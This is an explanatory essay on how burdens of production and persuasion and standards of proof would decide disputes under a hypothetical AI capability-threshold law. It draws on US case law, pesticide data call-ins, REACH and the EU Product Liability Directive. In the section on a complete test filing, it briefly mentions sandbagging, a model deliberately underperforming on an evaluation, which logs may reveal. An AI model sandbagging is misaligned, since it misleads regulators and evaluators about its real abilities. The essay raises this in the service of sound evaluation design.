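# Burden of production and burden of persuasion in regulatory threshold decisions

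## The two burdens and the disputed test result

In law, the burden of proof determines which side must prove a disputed fact and which side loses if nobody can prove it. Lawyers in common-law countries, such as England, the United States and Australia, divide it into two. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decider to consider an issue at all. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing the issue if the decider, after weighing all the evidence, remains unconvinced. The decider may be a judge, a jury, a government agency or, under a company's own policy, the company itself.

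Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any AI model that can complete more than half of a certain class of dangerous tasks. An agency believes a new model is above this capability threshold, and the developer believes it is below. Someone draws 100 tasks at random from the class, runs the model once on each, and counts about 50 successes.

The law as stated specifies only a level of ability, not who had to supply the test or who loses if the test leaves the decider in doubt. In that case, the model is free from the safeguards if the agency must persuade the decider that it is over the threshold, but the safeguards apply if the developer must persuade the decider that it is under.

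| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of production | The duty to put forward enough evidence for the decider to consider an issue; a party that fails it loses the issue without any weighing | The agency carries this burden, files no test results, and loses for that reason alone |
| Burden of persuasion | The risk of losing an issue if, after weighing all the evidence, the decider is not convinced to the required standard | The agency carries this burden, the score is 50, the decider cannot tell, and the safeguards do not apply |
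| Standard of proof | How convinced the decider must be | A score of 54 might satisfy "more likely than not" and fall short of "clear and convincing" |
| Prima facie case | Evidence that is enough, if unanswered, to justify a finding for the party who offers it | The agency files a score of 65, the developer files nothing, and the decider may find the model over the threshold |
| Presumption | A rule that proof of one fact obliges the decider to take another fact as true until the other side rebuts it | The law adds that after any score above 50 the decider must treat the model as over the threshold until the developer rebuts this |

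A rebuttal is the evidence or argument that a party offers to defeat a presumption or a prima facie case. Equipoise is the state in which the evidence supports both sides equally, and the burden of persuasion has its plainest effect there. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore illustrated that effect with an example from outside court, in a passage that *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reproduces. A wants M to invest in A's property, B wants M to keep the money, and M will invest only on learning that the property is profitable. If M stays in doubt, M does nothing, and B wins even without having said anything.

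The same party often carries both burdens, but not always. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, by Prakken and Sartor, gives the example of self-defence in a murder trial. The accused must produce some evidence of self-defence before the court will consider it. The prosecution must then persuade the court that the accused did not act in self-defence. An AI rule could similarly require the developer to hand over test results and the agency to persuade the decider that the results put the model over the threshold.

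### Why the score is only an estimate

The rule in the example concerns what the model can do across the whole class of dangerous tasks, which nobody observes directly. The test shows how the model did on 100 tasks from that class, on one occasion. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the trade outlet Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The legal question in the example is about generalized accuracy. A model that would complete 46 percent of the whole class can easily score 51 on one draw of 100 tasks, and a model that would complete 54 percent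 can as easily score 49.

*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a 37-question benchmark for comparing the reasoning of language models with that of people, shows how uncertain a score on a short test can be. Its analysis attributes the uncertainty of a single-run score to variation between runs and to the choice of questions. Ranking the models against people adds a third source, the choice of people who took the test. With all three counted, the best estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the 53rd percentile of human performance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from the bottom of the scale to the 91st percentile. For GPT-5, the estimate was the 98th percentile, with an interval from the 86th to the top. If a rule set its threshold at the median person, the GPT-5 result would settle whether the model exceeded it, while the GPT-4.1 result would leave that question almost entirely open.

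A test of 100 tasks is more precise than that, though perhaps less precise than its error bars suggest. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) examines the usual formula for error bars, which relies on the central limit theorem, by simulating tests of models whose true accuracy is known. With 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, so they made the results look slightly more certain than they were. Other standard methods did better in the same simulations.

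Longer tests reduce doubt but do not remove it when a model's true ability is close to the threshold. Distinguishing a true ability of 50.5 percent from 50 percent would take tens of thousands of tasks. Some results will therefore leave an honest and competent decision-maker unsure, and the law needs a rule for those cases.

### Thayer, Wigmore and the jury

For much of the nineteenth century, English and American courts used the phrase "burden of proof" for both burdens. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) recounts the history. In 1833 Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, tried to confine the phrase to what is now the burden of persuasion. He held that the party whose case requires proof of a fact carries that burden throughout, and that a prima facie case shifts only the burden of producing evidence to the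 other side. Few courts outside Massachusetts adopted this usage. In an 1898 treatise, James Bradley Thayer catalogued the competing uses and set out the two main senses. In one, the burden belongs to the party "who will lose the case if he does not make this proposition out". In the other, it is the duty of going forward with argument or evidence. Thayer thought it intolerable to use a single expression for both. A few years later, Wigmore complained of a "lamentable ambiguity of phrase" and called the first burden the risk of non-persuasion, a term many lawyers still use.

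Wigmore also assigned each burden to a different decision-maker and stage of the trial. In a jury trial, the judge rules first, and decides only whether there is evidence on which a jury could properly find for the party that must produce it. If there is none, the judge decides the issue without the jury. This kept juries, in Wigmore's words, "within the bounds of reasonable action". If the evidence passes, the jury weighs it, and the judge must tell the jurors which side loses if they end in doubt. Prakken and Sartor collect several formulas for how much evidence the burden of production requires, from a "scintilla" to evidence on which reasonable minds could differ, all well below what the burden of persuasion requires. They call both levels standards of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court uses that term only for the burden of persuasion, which is clearer.

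Confusing the two burdens still had practical consequences after 1946. The Administrative Procedure Act of that year, which governs hearings before US federal agencies, puts the "burden of proof" on the proponent of a rule or order but does not define the phrase. The Department of Labor followed a "true doubt" rule, under which a worker who claimed benefits won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. The widow of Michael Santoro, who had worked at a terminal, won an award under this rule after the administrative judge found the two sides' evidence equally probative. The rule could stand if the Act's phrase meant only the burden of production, but it was unlawful if the phrase meant the burden of persuasion, because it made the employer lose when the evidence was tied.

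In *Greenwich Collieries* the justices held, by six votes to three, that "burden of proof" meant the burden of persuasion, because the legal profession had largely settled on that meaning by 1946. Justice Souter, in dissent, had a good deal of evidence that it meant the burden of production. The committee reports on the bill described the burden as one of "coming forward" and placed it on both parties, which makes sense only for production. Thayer himself, in an article of 1890, had wanted to reserve the phrase for production. The case shows the risk of writing only "burden of proof" in a rule about AI models.

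### Agencies that investigate and decide

The AI example has no jury, and an agency may well test the model, assess the result and issue the order itself. Part of the old arrangement then loses its purpose. Some of it remains when a judge sits alone. Williams (2003), in *Burdens and Standards in Civil Litigation*, notes that a party can still argue, when the opponent has finished presenting evidence, that there is no case to answer, and a judge who agrees will not consider the issue further. An agency that collects its own evidence has no such pause between producing the evidence and weighing it.

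The burden of production survives only as a limit on what the agency may do with an empty or one-sided record. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that holds a hearing may impose a sanction only on reliable, probative and substantial evidence. The committee reports of 1945 and 1946 add that an agency may not "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve credible evidence". If a developer seeking a licence files a credible test result below the threshold, the agency has to answer it with evidence or accept it. Some agencies also restore the separation of roles internally. At the National Labor Relations Board, the General Counsel brings the case and must persuade the Board.

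The burden of persuasion still applies in full to an agency's decision because it never depended on having a jury. An agency can be as unsure as a jury, but the safeguards still either apply or do not. It is harder to check how the burden was applied when the same officials investigate and decide. Unless they must give reasons, nobody outside the agency can tell whether they resolved a doubt by following the rule or their first suspicion.

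The Act's word "proponent" is also ambiguous, as two New York bar committees pointed out in a joint report in 1945. They observed that in a licence hearing, the proponent seems to be the applicant if the order grants the licence and the agency if the order refuses it. The 100-task example has the same ambiguity. A developer that needs permission to release the model looks like the proponent, and so does an agency that wants to impose safeguards on a model already in use. The factual question and the score are the same in both cases, but which side loses a tie may depend on whether the law requires approval in advance.

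### The same line in civil-law systems

Civil-law systems, the codified systems found in much of continental Europe, mostly leave the distinction implicit, according to Prakken and Sartor. German doctrine is an exception. It separates a subjective burden of proof (*subjektive Beweislast*, also *Beweisführungslast*), the duty to bring the evidence, from an objective burden of proof (*objektive Beweislast*), the risk that the fact remains unproven. The first corresponds roughly to the burden of production and the second to the burden of persuasion. "Subjective" here refers to what a party must do and "objective" to the outcome alone, not to opinion and fact. The objective burden therefore makes sense even where officials gathered all the evidence themselves, so the German pair fits an agency that runs its own tests rather better than the Anglo-American pair does.

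Italian criminal procedure divides the burdens as a common-law murder trial does, although it developed without the Anglo-American division of labour between judge and jury. An accused person who pleads a justification such as self-defence must produce enough evidence to raise a doubt about whether it existed, and the prosecutor must then persuade the court that it did not. Prakken and Sartor cite article 530 of the Italian code of criminal procedure, under which the judge must acquit if the doubt remains.

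### The tactical burden

Now suppose the agency carries both burdens and files a score of 65. No rule requires the developer to reply, but staying silent would be foolish, because a decider who sees only that score will probably find for the agency. Williams calls this pressure the tactical burden, which a party carries when it risks losing the issue unless it offers further evidence.

Prakken and Sartor adopt the term and explain why the tactical burden is not a legal duty. The law assigns the burdens of production and persuasion, issue by issue. The tactical burden arises from the evidence so far and each party's own guess about who would win if the proceedings stopped there, so it can change sides any number of times. If the developer answers the score of 65 with a second test, on 100 new tasks, and the model scores 44, the tactical burden shifts to the agency. If the agency then shows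 that the developer ran the second test with half the usual computing time, the burden shifts back to the developer.

The tactical burden also has no fixed standard, because how much a party must do depends on which party has the burden of persuasion. Here the agency has it, so the agency must convince the decider that the model is over the threshold. The developer only needs to create enough doubt, and can do that by showing that the first test was unreliable, without proving that the model is under the threshold.

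Judges and textbook writers often say that the burden "shifts" once one side has made a prima facie case. Shaw used that language in 1833, and the U.S. Supreme Court used it again in 1994 about licence hearings. Williams, like Prakken and Sartor, thinks this is a mistake. On their account, a party that has met its burden of production has discharged it, and only the tactical burden moves. Williams traces part of the confusion to Thayer, whose second sense of "burden of proof" covered evidence produced "at any later moment" in the trial and so mixed the legal duty with the tactical pressure. The difference is narrow but real, because a party that fails a burden of production loses as a matter of law, whereas a party that ignores a tactical burden usually loses but may not. A decision-maker who distrusts the agency's test, for example, can still rule for a developer who doesn't respond to it.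 Presumptions are hard to fit into this account, because an unanswered presumption makes the loss certain, and lawyers disagree about whether any burden has then moved.

Williams notes that appeal courts have overturned verdicts because the trial judge told the jury that a party carried the burden of persuasion when it carried only the burden of production. A statute providing that "the burden shifts to the developer" after a score above 50 would invite the same error. The phrase could mean that the developer would be wise to respond, that it must file some evidence or lose, or that it must prove that the model is under the threshold. A developer with a second score of 50 would lose only under the third reading.

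## What the duty to produce evidence demands

A rule that a party must file some evidence or lose needs a measure of how much is enough. In common-law courts, the party must offer enough evidence that a reasonable decider could find in its favor. Wigmore assigned this question to the judge, and it is often called the sufficiency test.

### Who produces first, and how much

Usually the party that carries the burden of persuasion must also produce evidence first, although self-defence in a murder trial is an exception. Benson (2008), in *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume*, gives the common justification that a person who sues disturbs the existing order and should have to supply the grounds for doing so. *Some Phases of Presumptions, Particularly Regarding Negotiable Instruments* (1934), an article on New Jersey law, observes that no court would let a plaintiff open the trial by demanding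 that the defendant show why he should not pay.

Benson illustrates the test with a wrongful-death case in which the defendant disputes the cause of death. When the plaintiff has finished presenting evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to end the case. The judge then decides whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on causation by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not). If not, the judge directs a verdict against the plaintiff. Otherwise the trial goes on. At this stage, American judges must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party that offered it, and they leave the jury to decide which witnesses to believe.

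The plaintiff must produce evidence of every fact the claim requires. According to the New Jersey article, missing evidence on any one of them leads to a nonsuit, a ruling that ends the case because the plaintiff's proof cannot support the claim. In the 100-task example, an agency with both burdens would need evidence that the tasks belong to the class named in the law, that the model it tested is the one the developer released, and that this model can complete more than half of the tasks in that class. An agency that showed a score of 80 but had no evidence connecting the tested version to the released one would fail to meet its burden of production.

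A presumption can sometimes fill such a gap. Someone who sues on a promissory note does not have to begin by proving that the signer received something of value, because the law presumes it. A law on AI models could likewise presume that the released version has the abilities of the last version tested.

A party that fails the test loses the issue, but its failure does not prove the opposite. The same is true outside court, where officials apply the test themselves, though the consequences differ. Officials may reject an application, suspend a company's existing permission, or treat the disputed fact as established against the party that supplied no evidence.

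### Enough to be considered, enough to win

Courts seldom put numbers on these tests, but the tests can be ordered on a line from 0 to 1, where each point is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the model is over the threshold. The agency carries both burdens, and the standard of proof is "more likely than not".

```
0                0.3           0.5                               1
|----------------|-------------|---------------------------------|
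  not enough to    enough to be  enough to win
  be considered    considered
```

The mark at 0.5 follows from the standard of proof. The mark at 0.3 is only an illustration, but it must be below 0.5 because reasonable people read the same evidence differently. A judge who puts the probability at 0.4 may accept that a reasonable juror could put it at 0.55, and must then let the jury decide. If reasonable estimates can differ from the judge's by up to 0.2, the evidence is worth considering once the judge puts the probability at about 0.3 or higher. Michigan's courts express the same idea without numbers by requiring "substantial" evidence, which Benson explains as more than a scintilla but possibly less than a preponderance.

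A test score can be converted to a probability on the same scale. If every level of ability was equally likely before the test, a score of 48 out of 100 gives a probability of about 0.35 that the model's true ability is above 50 percent. On the figures above, an agency that files only this score meets the burden of production but loses on the burden of persuasion. A score of 45 gives a probability of about 0.16, so the agency would fail to meet the burden of production unless it had other evidence, such as proof that the test understated the model's ability.

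The lower mark rises with the standard of proof. In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), a libel case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that when a plaintiff must prove a fact by clear and convincing evidence, the judge must ask whether a reasonable jury could find it proved to that standard. If "clear and convincing" meant a probability of 0.75, the same spread of reasonable readings would put the lower mark at 0.55. An agency held to that standard could have evidence that its claim was slightly more likely true than not and still fail to get the claim considered.

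### The pesticide data call-in

A regulator often has to judge a product when only the manufacturer has the evidence, or the means to generate it. American pesticide law addresses this with the data call-in, under section 3(c)(2)(B) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). A company may sell a pesticide only while it holds a registration. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order the holder to submit specific studies by a deadline, and can suspend the registration if the holder does not.

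One example is the herbicide DCPA, sold as Dacthal and used mainly on crops such as broccoli and onions. In January 2013, EPA ordered AMVAC, the only registrant, to submit numerous studies within three years, including one on DCPA's effects on the thyroid in adults and before birth (EPA, 2023). The set was still incomplete in April 2022, six years after the deadline, and EPA issued a notice of intent to suspend the registration. AMVAC asked for a hearing. An administrative law judge ruled for EPA in May 2023, and the suspension took effect on 22 August.

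EPA suspended DCPA because AMVAC had not supplied complete data, and it did not have to show that DCPA was dangerous. Preliminary data suggested that DCPA affected the thyroid at lower doses than scientists had known of, but EPA said it could not finish the risk assessment without the complete data. EPA lifted the suspension in November 2023, after AMVAC had supplied the missing data.

The hearing is correspondingly narrow. An EPA suspension notice published on the US government's govinfo site gives a company 30 days to request a hearing. There, the company may contest only whether it failed to take the actions listed in the notice and whether EPA's decision about existing stocks of the product is consistent with the statute. It may not argue that EPA was wrong to ask for the data or that the data would be of no use. Because no other issues are allowed, it also cannot defend itself by arguing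 that the product is safe. That argument belongs in a cancellation hearing, where safety is the issue and the burdens work differently.

A year later, EPA did act on a finding of danger. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate* contrasts the two measures. The 2023 suspension covered only the concentrated product manufacturers use to make the herbicide, and farmers could keep using what was already on the market. In August 2024, EPA found an imminent hazard to the unborn babies of pregnant farmworkers and others living near treated fields, and it stopped the sale of every DCPA product with an emergency order, the first of its kind in almost 40 years.

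The data call-in eventually produced the evidence, but AMVAC kept its registration for the more than seven years between the deadline and the suspension. The thyroid study arrived in August 2022, four months after the notice of intent to suspend and a year before the suspension itself. EPA states that the suspension rested "solely" on other data that were still outstanding. The dates suggest that the threat of suspension did more to bring in the study than the suspension itself could have. EPA describes such notices as very rarely used.

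### No data, no market

Article 5 of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, is headed "No data, no market" (reproduced in *Registration of Substances*, 2020). Where REACH requires registration, companies may not manufacture a substance in the EU or place it on the market until they have registered it. *Registration*, a guidance page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), explains that this duty generally begins at one tonne a year. To register, a company must collect information on the substance's properties and uses, assess its hazards, and send a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The amount of data required depends on the quantity of the substance.

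AMVAC could keep selling while its studies were overdue. In contrast, a company that sends ECHA nothing has no right to start selling, and ECHA does not need to open a case against it, so delay hurts the company rather than the regulator.

The rule is much weaker against a company that submits poor data. Under Article 20 of REACH, ECHA checks that a new dossier contains every required element, but it does not check the quality or adequacy of the data. ECHA can examine quality later, in a procedure called evaluation, and order the company to supply more data. A company that ignores the order may still keep its registration. According to an ECHA paper summarised in *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions*, a notice from the chemicals news service Chemycal, the agency has no power under the present text of REACH to revoke a registration on that ground. National authorities can still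 impose penalties.

The European Commission had planned to close this gap. Its 2020 chemicals strategy announced a revision of REACH that would, among other things, let ECHA revoke the registrations of companies with non-compliant dossiers. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission's internal review board rejected a first version of the proposal in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 the responsible commissioner told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue it.

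### When missing evidence creates a presumption

Under pesticide and chemicals law, a company that fails to produce data loses a permission, but the question of safety stays open. A law can go further and require the decision-maker to resolve the disputed question against the party that withheld the evidence. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does this in compensation claims by people harmed by defective products. Its definition of a product covers software, including AI systems.

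Under Article 10, the claimant must ordinarily prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. Claimants often cannot do this without the manufacturer's records. Article 9 therefore lets claimants ask the court to order disclosure once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The Directive gives no figure for plausibility, but the threshold is presumably well below the level needed to win, since the claimant has not yet seen the records. A defendant can obtain disclosure from the claimant in a similar way. The court must limit either order to what is necessary and proportionate and take account of trade secrets.

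Suppose a patient receives an overdose from a software-controlled insulin pump. She files the hospital's report and the doses shown on the pump's display, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the pump's internal logs. If the manufacturer does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the pump was defective. The patient must still prove her injury and its cause, although a separate presumption may help with causation if the injury is typical of the defect. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption of defectiveness, for example by showing that the pump worked correctly and a nurse entered the wrong dose.

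Such a rule is justified because a party with helpful evidence would normally produce it. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Hammond Packing Co. v. Arkansas* (1909), when it upheld a judgment against a company that had refused to produce documents and witnesses. The Court treated the refusal as an admission that the company's defence had no merit. The inference is weaker when a party has another motive for withholding evidence, such as protecting a trade secret, which is one reason the Directive lets courts keep disclosed material confidential.

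The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive, which has no such disclosure rules, continues to govern earlier products.

The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A court may order a company to compile existing records into a new document, but Article 9 does not require the company to run a test it has not done. The presumption therefore applies to a company that ran a test and withheld the result, but not to one that never ran the test.

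### A complete showing for the 100-task test

If an AI law ordered a developer to produce "test results", the developer could comply by sending a single number. How high or low the number was would largely determine whether it satisfied the sufficiency test.

A high score is direct evidence of ability, because the model completed the tasks. A low score may mean either that the model cannot do the tasks or that the testers did not bring out what it can do. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's abilities elicitation. It includes writing better instructions, giving the model software tools and more computing time, allowing it several attempts, and sometimes training it further on similar tasks. A developer that files a score of 35 without describing its elicitation has shown that the model did badly on one occasion, but not that it is unable to do better.

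High scores can also mislead, because the model may have been trained on the tasks or the grader may have been lenient. A complete filing would let the decision-maker check whether the scores are too high or too low.

| What the developer files | What the decider can check |
|---|---|
| The score of every run, including abandoned runs | Whether the reported score is typical of the results |
| The 100 tasks and the method of drawing them | Whether they represent the class named in the law, and whether the model met them in training |
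| The exact model version and its settings | Whether the tested model is the one on sale |
| The tools, computing time, attempts and extra training used | Whether the testers tried hard enough for a low score to mean inability |
| The grading rules and the graded answers | Whether the count of successes is right |
| The raw logs, which record what the model did on each task | Why it failed where it failed |

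Requiring developers to report every run guards against selective reporting. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and a model's true ability is exactly that. The developer tests it three times, on 100 new tasks each time, and files only the lowest score, which will average about 46 percent. The developer hasn't falsified anything, but a model at the threshold now looks like it is probably below it.

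The logs can matter even more. Suppose the developer reports 44 successes in 100 tasks, and the logs show that the model refused to attempt 20 of the 56 tasks it failed. It succeeded on 44 of the 80 tasks it tried, or 55 percent. The refused tasks may have been harder than the rest, so 55 percent may be too high. But a user who finds a way around the refusals would have a more able model than the reported score suggests. Logs may also contain signs of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

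Disclosure on this scale may reveal dangerous instructions contained in task logs, or trade secrets in the description of the elicitation. An agency could address both concerns by inspecting the material at the developer's premises and leaving it out of the public file. The cost of a full filing is harder to avoid, and it bears on who should carry the duty.

A developer should not need a flawless test to have its evidence considered. If officials could reject a filing because they thought the elicitation was somewhat less thorough than it should be, they would be weighing the evidence while claiming only to check that it was filed. A workable rule would list the items to be filed, as a data call-in lists the required studies, and leave most arguments about their quality to the weighing stage. It would still need to set a minimum standard, because otherwise a one-sentence elicitation report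 would satisfy it.

### No test, or a weak one

If the developer has run no tests, an agency that carries both burdens and has no legal power to demand evidence has to test the model itself. Without adequate access to the model, the agency will fail the sufficiency test, and the safeguards will not apply. The developer therefore has a reason not to find out what its model can do.

A rule modelled on REACH would remove that advantage before release by barring the developer from putting the model on the market without a filed test. For a model already in use, the agency would need a power like the data call-in to order a test and suspend the model if the developer missed the deadline. The seven years EPA needed with DCPA would be far too long for AI models, which developers replace within months. Such a law would have to set short deadlines and perhaps impose the safeguards while the test was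 outstanding.

The law would first have to require developers to test their models, and could then presume that an untested model is over the threshold. Copying the Product Liability Directive would not be enough, because a developer that ran no test has no result to disclose. Courts do sometimes hold missing data against a party that never had the data, as the EU's General Court did in 2025 with the online retailer Zalando's user figures.

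The outcome is less certain when the test is weak. Suppose the developer files a score of 38 from a single run without tools, and files no logs. A check like ECHA's, which covers only whether each required item is present, would accept this filing if the law required only a score. EPA was stricter with AMVAC. It reports that it judged several of the studies the company submitted between 2013 and 2021 insufficient to answer the data call-in, so submitting an inadequate study did not discharge the duty. A developer with the burden of production would probably fail the sufficiency test too, because a reasonable decider could not tell from this score what the model would do with tools.

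The agency might be able to use the developer's weak test. Suppose the agency carries both burdens, has no test of its own, and can show that tools raised the scores of comparable models by about 15 points on similar tasks. Adding 15 to the developer's 38 gives an estimate of 53. The estimate is rough, and the developer could attack the comparison, but a reasonable decider could find on this evidence that the model is over the threshold. The agency would have met its burden of production but would still have to persuade the decider.

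## How the burden of persuasion settles close results

A party that passes the sufficiency test still has to win at the weighing stage, where the burden of persuasion applies. As a formula, the rule is:

```
The party with the burden wins only if
P(its claim, given all the evidence) > s
```

The party with the burden of persuasion wins only if P is greater than s, where P is the probability that its claim is true and s is the standard of proof, written as a number between 0.5 and 1. For "more likely than not", s is 0.5, so a party whose claim has a probability of exactly 0.5 loses. As Prakken and Sartor point out, the decider can rule against that party without believing that its claim is false.

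In the AI example, let P be the probability that the model is over the threshold. An agency with the burden wins only if P is above the standard s. A developer with the burden has to prove that the model is not over the threshold, which has probability 1 − P, so it wins only if P is below 1 − s. When P lies between 1 − s and s, neither side could meet the standard, so whichever party carries the burden loses. The test results that leave P in this range form the undecided band.

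The burden of persuasion is assigned separately for each issue. Prakken and Sartor give the example of a plaintiff who sues on a contract and a defendant who replies that she was insane when she accepted the offer. The plaintiff must prove the offer and the acceptance, and the defendant must prove the insanity. If the evidence on one of these issues is balanced, the party who had to prove it loses on that issue. An AI law could similarly require the agency to prove that a model is over the threshold and the developer to prove that the model qualifies for a research exemption.

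### Two benefit claims that ended in a tie

In *Greenwich Collieries*, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide who loses when P is exactly 0.5. The case concerned claims by Michael Santoro's widow and by Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and applied for disability benefits. Ondecko needed findings that he had black lung disease, that it totally disabled him, and that coal mining had caused it. The administrative law judge relied on the true doubt rule for the disease and the disability, and for the cause on a presumption that mining is responsible when a miner with the disease has worked in the mines for at least ten years.

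The Court held that a claimant must lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. It had already decided in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that the standard under the same provision of the Administrative Procedure Act is a preponderance of the evidence. Together, the two decisions set s at 0.5 in the formula above. Under the true doubt rule, a claimant won if P was 0.5 or more, but since 1994 P has had to be more than 0.5.

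In theory, the two rules give different results only when the evidence is exactly balanced. Yet the Department of Labor had applied its rule to harbour workers' claims for more than 50 years and defended it before the Supreme Court, probably because judges cannot measure probabilities finely. A judge who finds two conflicting medical reports equally good has not calculated a probability of exactly 0.5, and might say the same if it were 0.45 or 0.55. The true doubt rule also let a judge stop once the evidence looked balanced. After the Supreme Court's decision, an earlier finding of balance did not automatically defeat a claim. The judge had to weigh the evidence again and decide whether the claimant had a preponderance.

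Congress can still give ties to the other side, because the Act's rule applies "except as otherwise provided by statute". The Department argued that its own regulation, which gave claimants the benefit of all reasonable doubt, had done this for black lung claims. The Court found the regulation too ambiguous, without deciding whether a clearer one would have been valid. It objected that the Department's view of the Act would let every agency choose who carries the burden of persuasion. An American agency that proposed safeguards for an AI model in a hearing under the Act would probably need a statute to count doubtful scores as over the threshold.

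### The 100-task test under three standards

A numerical version of the AI example assumes that tasks are drawn at random, the grading is correct, and the model's ability does not change during the test. It also assumes that the decider has no evidence besides the test score and, as in the earlier calculation for a score of 48, starts by treating every level of ability as equally likely (a uniform prior).

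Under these assumptions, if the model scores k, the probability that its true ability exceeds half equals the probability of getting at most k heads in 101 tosses of a fair coin. For a score of 50, this probability is exactly 50 percent, because 101 tosses are as likely to give 50 heads or fewer as 51 or more.

The table shows whether the safeguards apply at each of ten scores. "Depends" means that they apply only if the developer, rather than the agency, carries the burden.

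| Score | Probability that true ability exceeds half | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 4% | No | No | No |
| 42 | 6% | No | No | Depends |
| 46 | 21% | No | No | Depends |
| 47 | 28% | No | Depends | Depends |
| 50 | 50% | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| 53 | 72% | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| 54 | 79% | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| 55 | 84% | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| 58 | 94% | Yes | Yes | Depends |
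| 59 | 96% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At a standard of 0.5 ("more likely than not"), only a score of 50 is undecided. The undecided band runs from 47 to 53 at 0.75, and from 42 to 58 at 0.95. Who carries the burden therefore seldom matters at 0.5, but under a demanding standard it decides many cases, including some that are not especially close. At 0.95, a model that scores 55 is 84 percent likely to be over the threshold, yet the safeguards don't apply to it if the agency carries the burden. If the developer carries the burden, the safeguards apply even to a model that scores 45, which is 84 percent likely to be under the threshold.

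How often a score falls in the band depends on which models come before the decider. If every ability really were equally likely, every score from 0 to 100 would be too. The allocation of the burden would then determine the outcome in about 1 percent of cases at s = 0.5, 7 percent at 0.75 and 17 percent at 0.95. Disputes are more likely to involve models near the threshold. For a model whose true ability is exactly 50 percent, the figures are 8, 52 and 91 percent, and for one at 60 percent they are 1, 9 and 38 percent.

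A longer test narrows the band slowly. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks make the band about a third as wide. With 1,000 tasks and s at 0.95, the band runs from about 47.4 to 52.6 percent.

### Fitness to stand trial

The same effect arises when American courts decide whether a defendant is mentally competent to stand trial. California presumed competence and required the defendant to prove incompetence by a preponderance of the evidence. A defendant whom a jury had found competent argued that this rule was unconstitutional, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Medina v. California* (1992). The Court reasoned in part that the allocation of the burden changes the outcome "only in a narrow class of cases", those in which the evidence of competence and the evidence of incompetence are equally strong.

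Oklahoma also required defendants to prove that they were incompetent to stand trial, but by clear and convincing evidence. In *Cooper v. Oklahoma* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this standard violated due process because it allowed the state to try a defendant who was more likely than not incompetent. If "clear and convincing" meant a probability of 0.75, Oklahoma could have tried every defendant whose probability of incompetence was between 0.5 and 0.75. Under this higher standard, the burden of persuasion decided a much larger group of cases than ties alone.

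In a separate opinion in *Medina*, reproduced by the O'Connor Institute, Justice O'Connor argued that if the prosecution had to prove competence, defendants would have less reason to cooperate with psychiatric examiners, because an inconclusive examination would help the defence. An AI rule could give developers a similar incentive to keep the evidence inconclusive. Suppose the agency must prove its case to a standard of 0.95, and the developer chooses the length of the test. With only 20 tasks, the model could complete 13, or 65 percent, and still fall within the undecided band, so the safeguards would not apply. If the developer carried the burden instead and believed its model was under the threshold, it would want a longer, more precise test.

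The developer has much less incentive to run a short test when the standard is 0.5. A short test still leaves the decider less sure, but any score above half favours the agency. Regulating how the developer tests therefore matters more when the agency must meet a high standard.

### Setting the standard from the cost of errors

Lawmakers could choose s by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let C_r be the cost of a wrongful restriction, which puts safeguards on a model that is under the threshold. Let C_w be the cost of a wrongful release, which leaves a model over the threshold without them. Restricting the model is a mistake with probability 1 − P, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C_r. Releasing the model is a mistake with probability P, so its expected cost is P × C_w. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

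```
P × C_w > (1 − P) × C_r
```

which rearranges to

```
P > C_r / (C_r + C_w)
```

Suppose a wrongful restriction costs $10 million in lost sales and unnecessary work, and a wrongful release causes $90 million of harm on average. The cutoff is 10 / (10 + 90), or 0.1. A model that scores 46 has a 21 percent probability of being over the threshold. Releasing it has an expected cost of about $19 million and restricting it about $8 million, so the decider should impose the safeguards even though the model is probably under the threshold. With these figures, the safeguards apply to scores of 44 and above.

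A cutoff of 0.1 is the same as requiring the developer to prove, to a standard of 0.9, that the model is under the threshold. An agency that carries the burden at a standard of 0.5 or more cannot achieve this cutoff, because it loses whenever the model is probably under the threshold. If the relative seriousness of the two mistakes were reversed, the cutoff would be 0.9, the agency would carry the burden, and the safeguards would apply from a score of 57. Comparing the seriousness of the mistakes therefore determines both who carries the burden and what standard they must meet. If the mistakes are equally serious, the cutoff is 0.5 and the burden matters only in a tie, where this comparison favors neither side.

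Criminal law reflects a similar judgement. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the prosecution must show that the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91.
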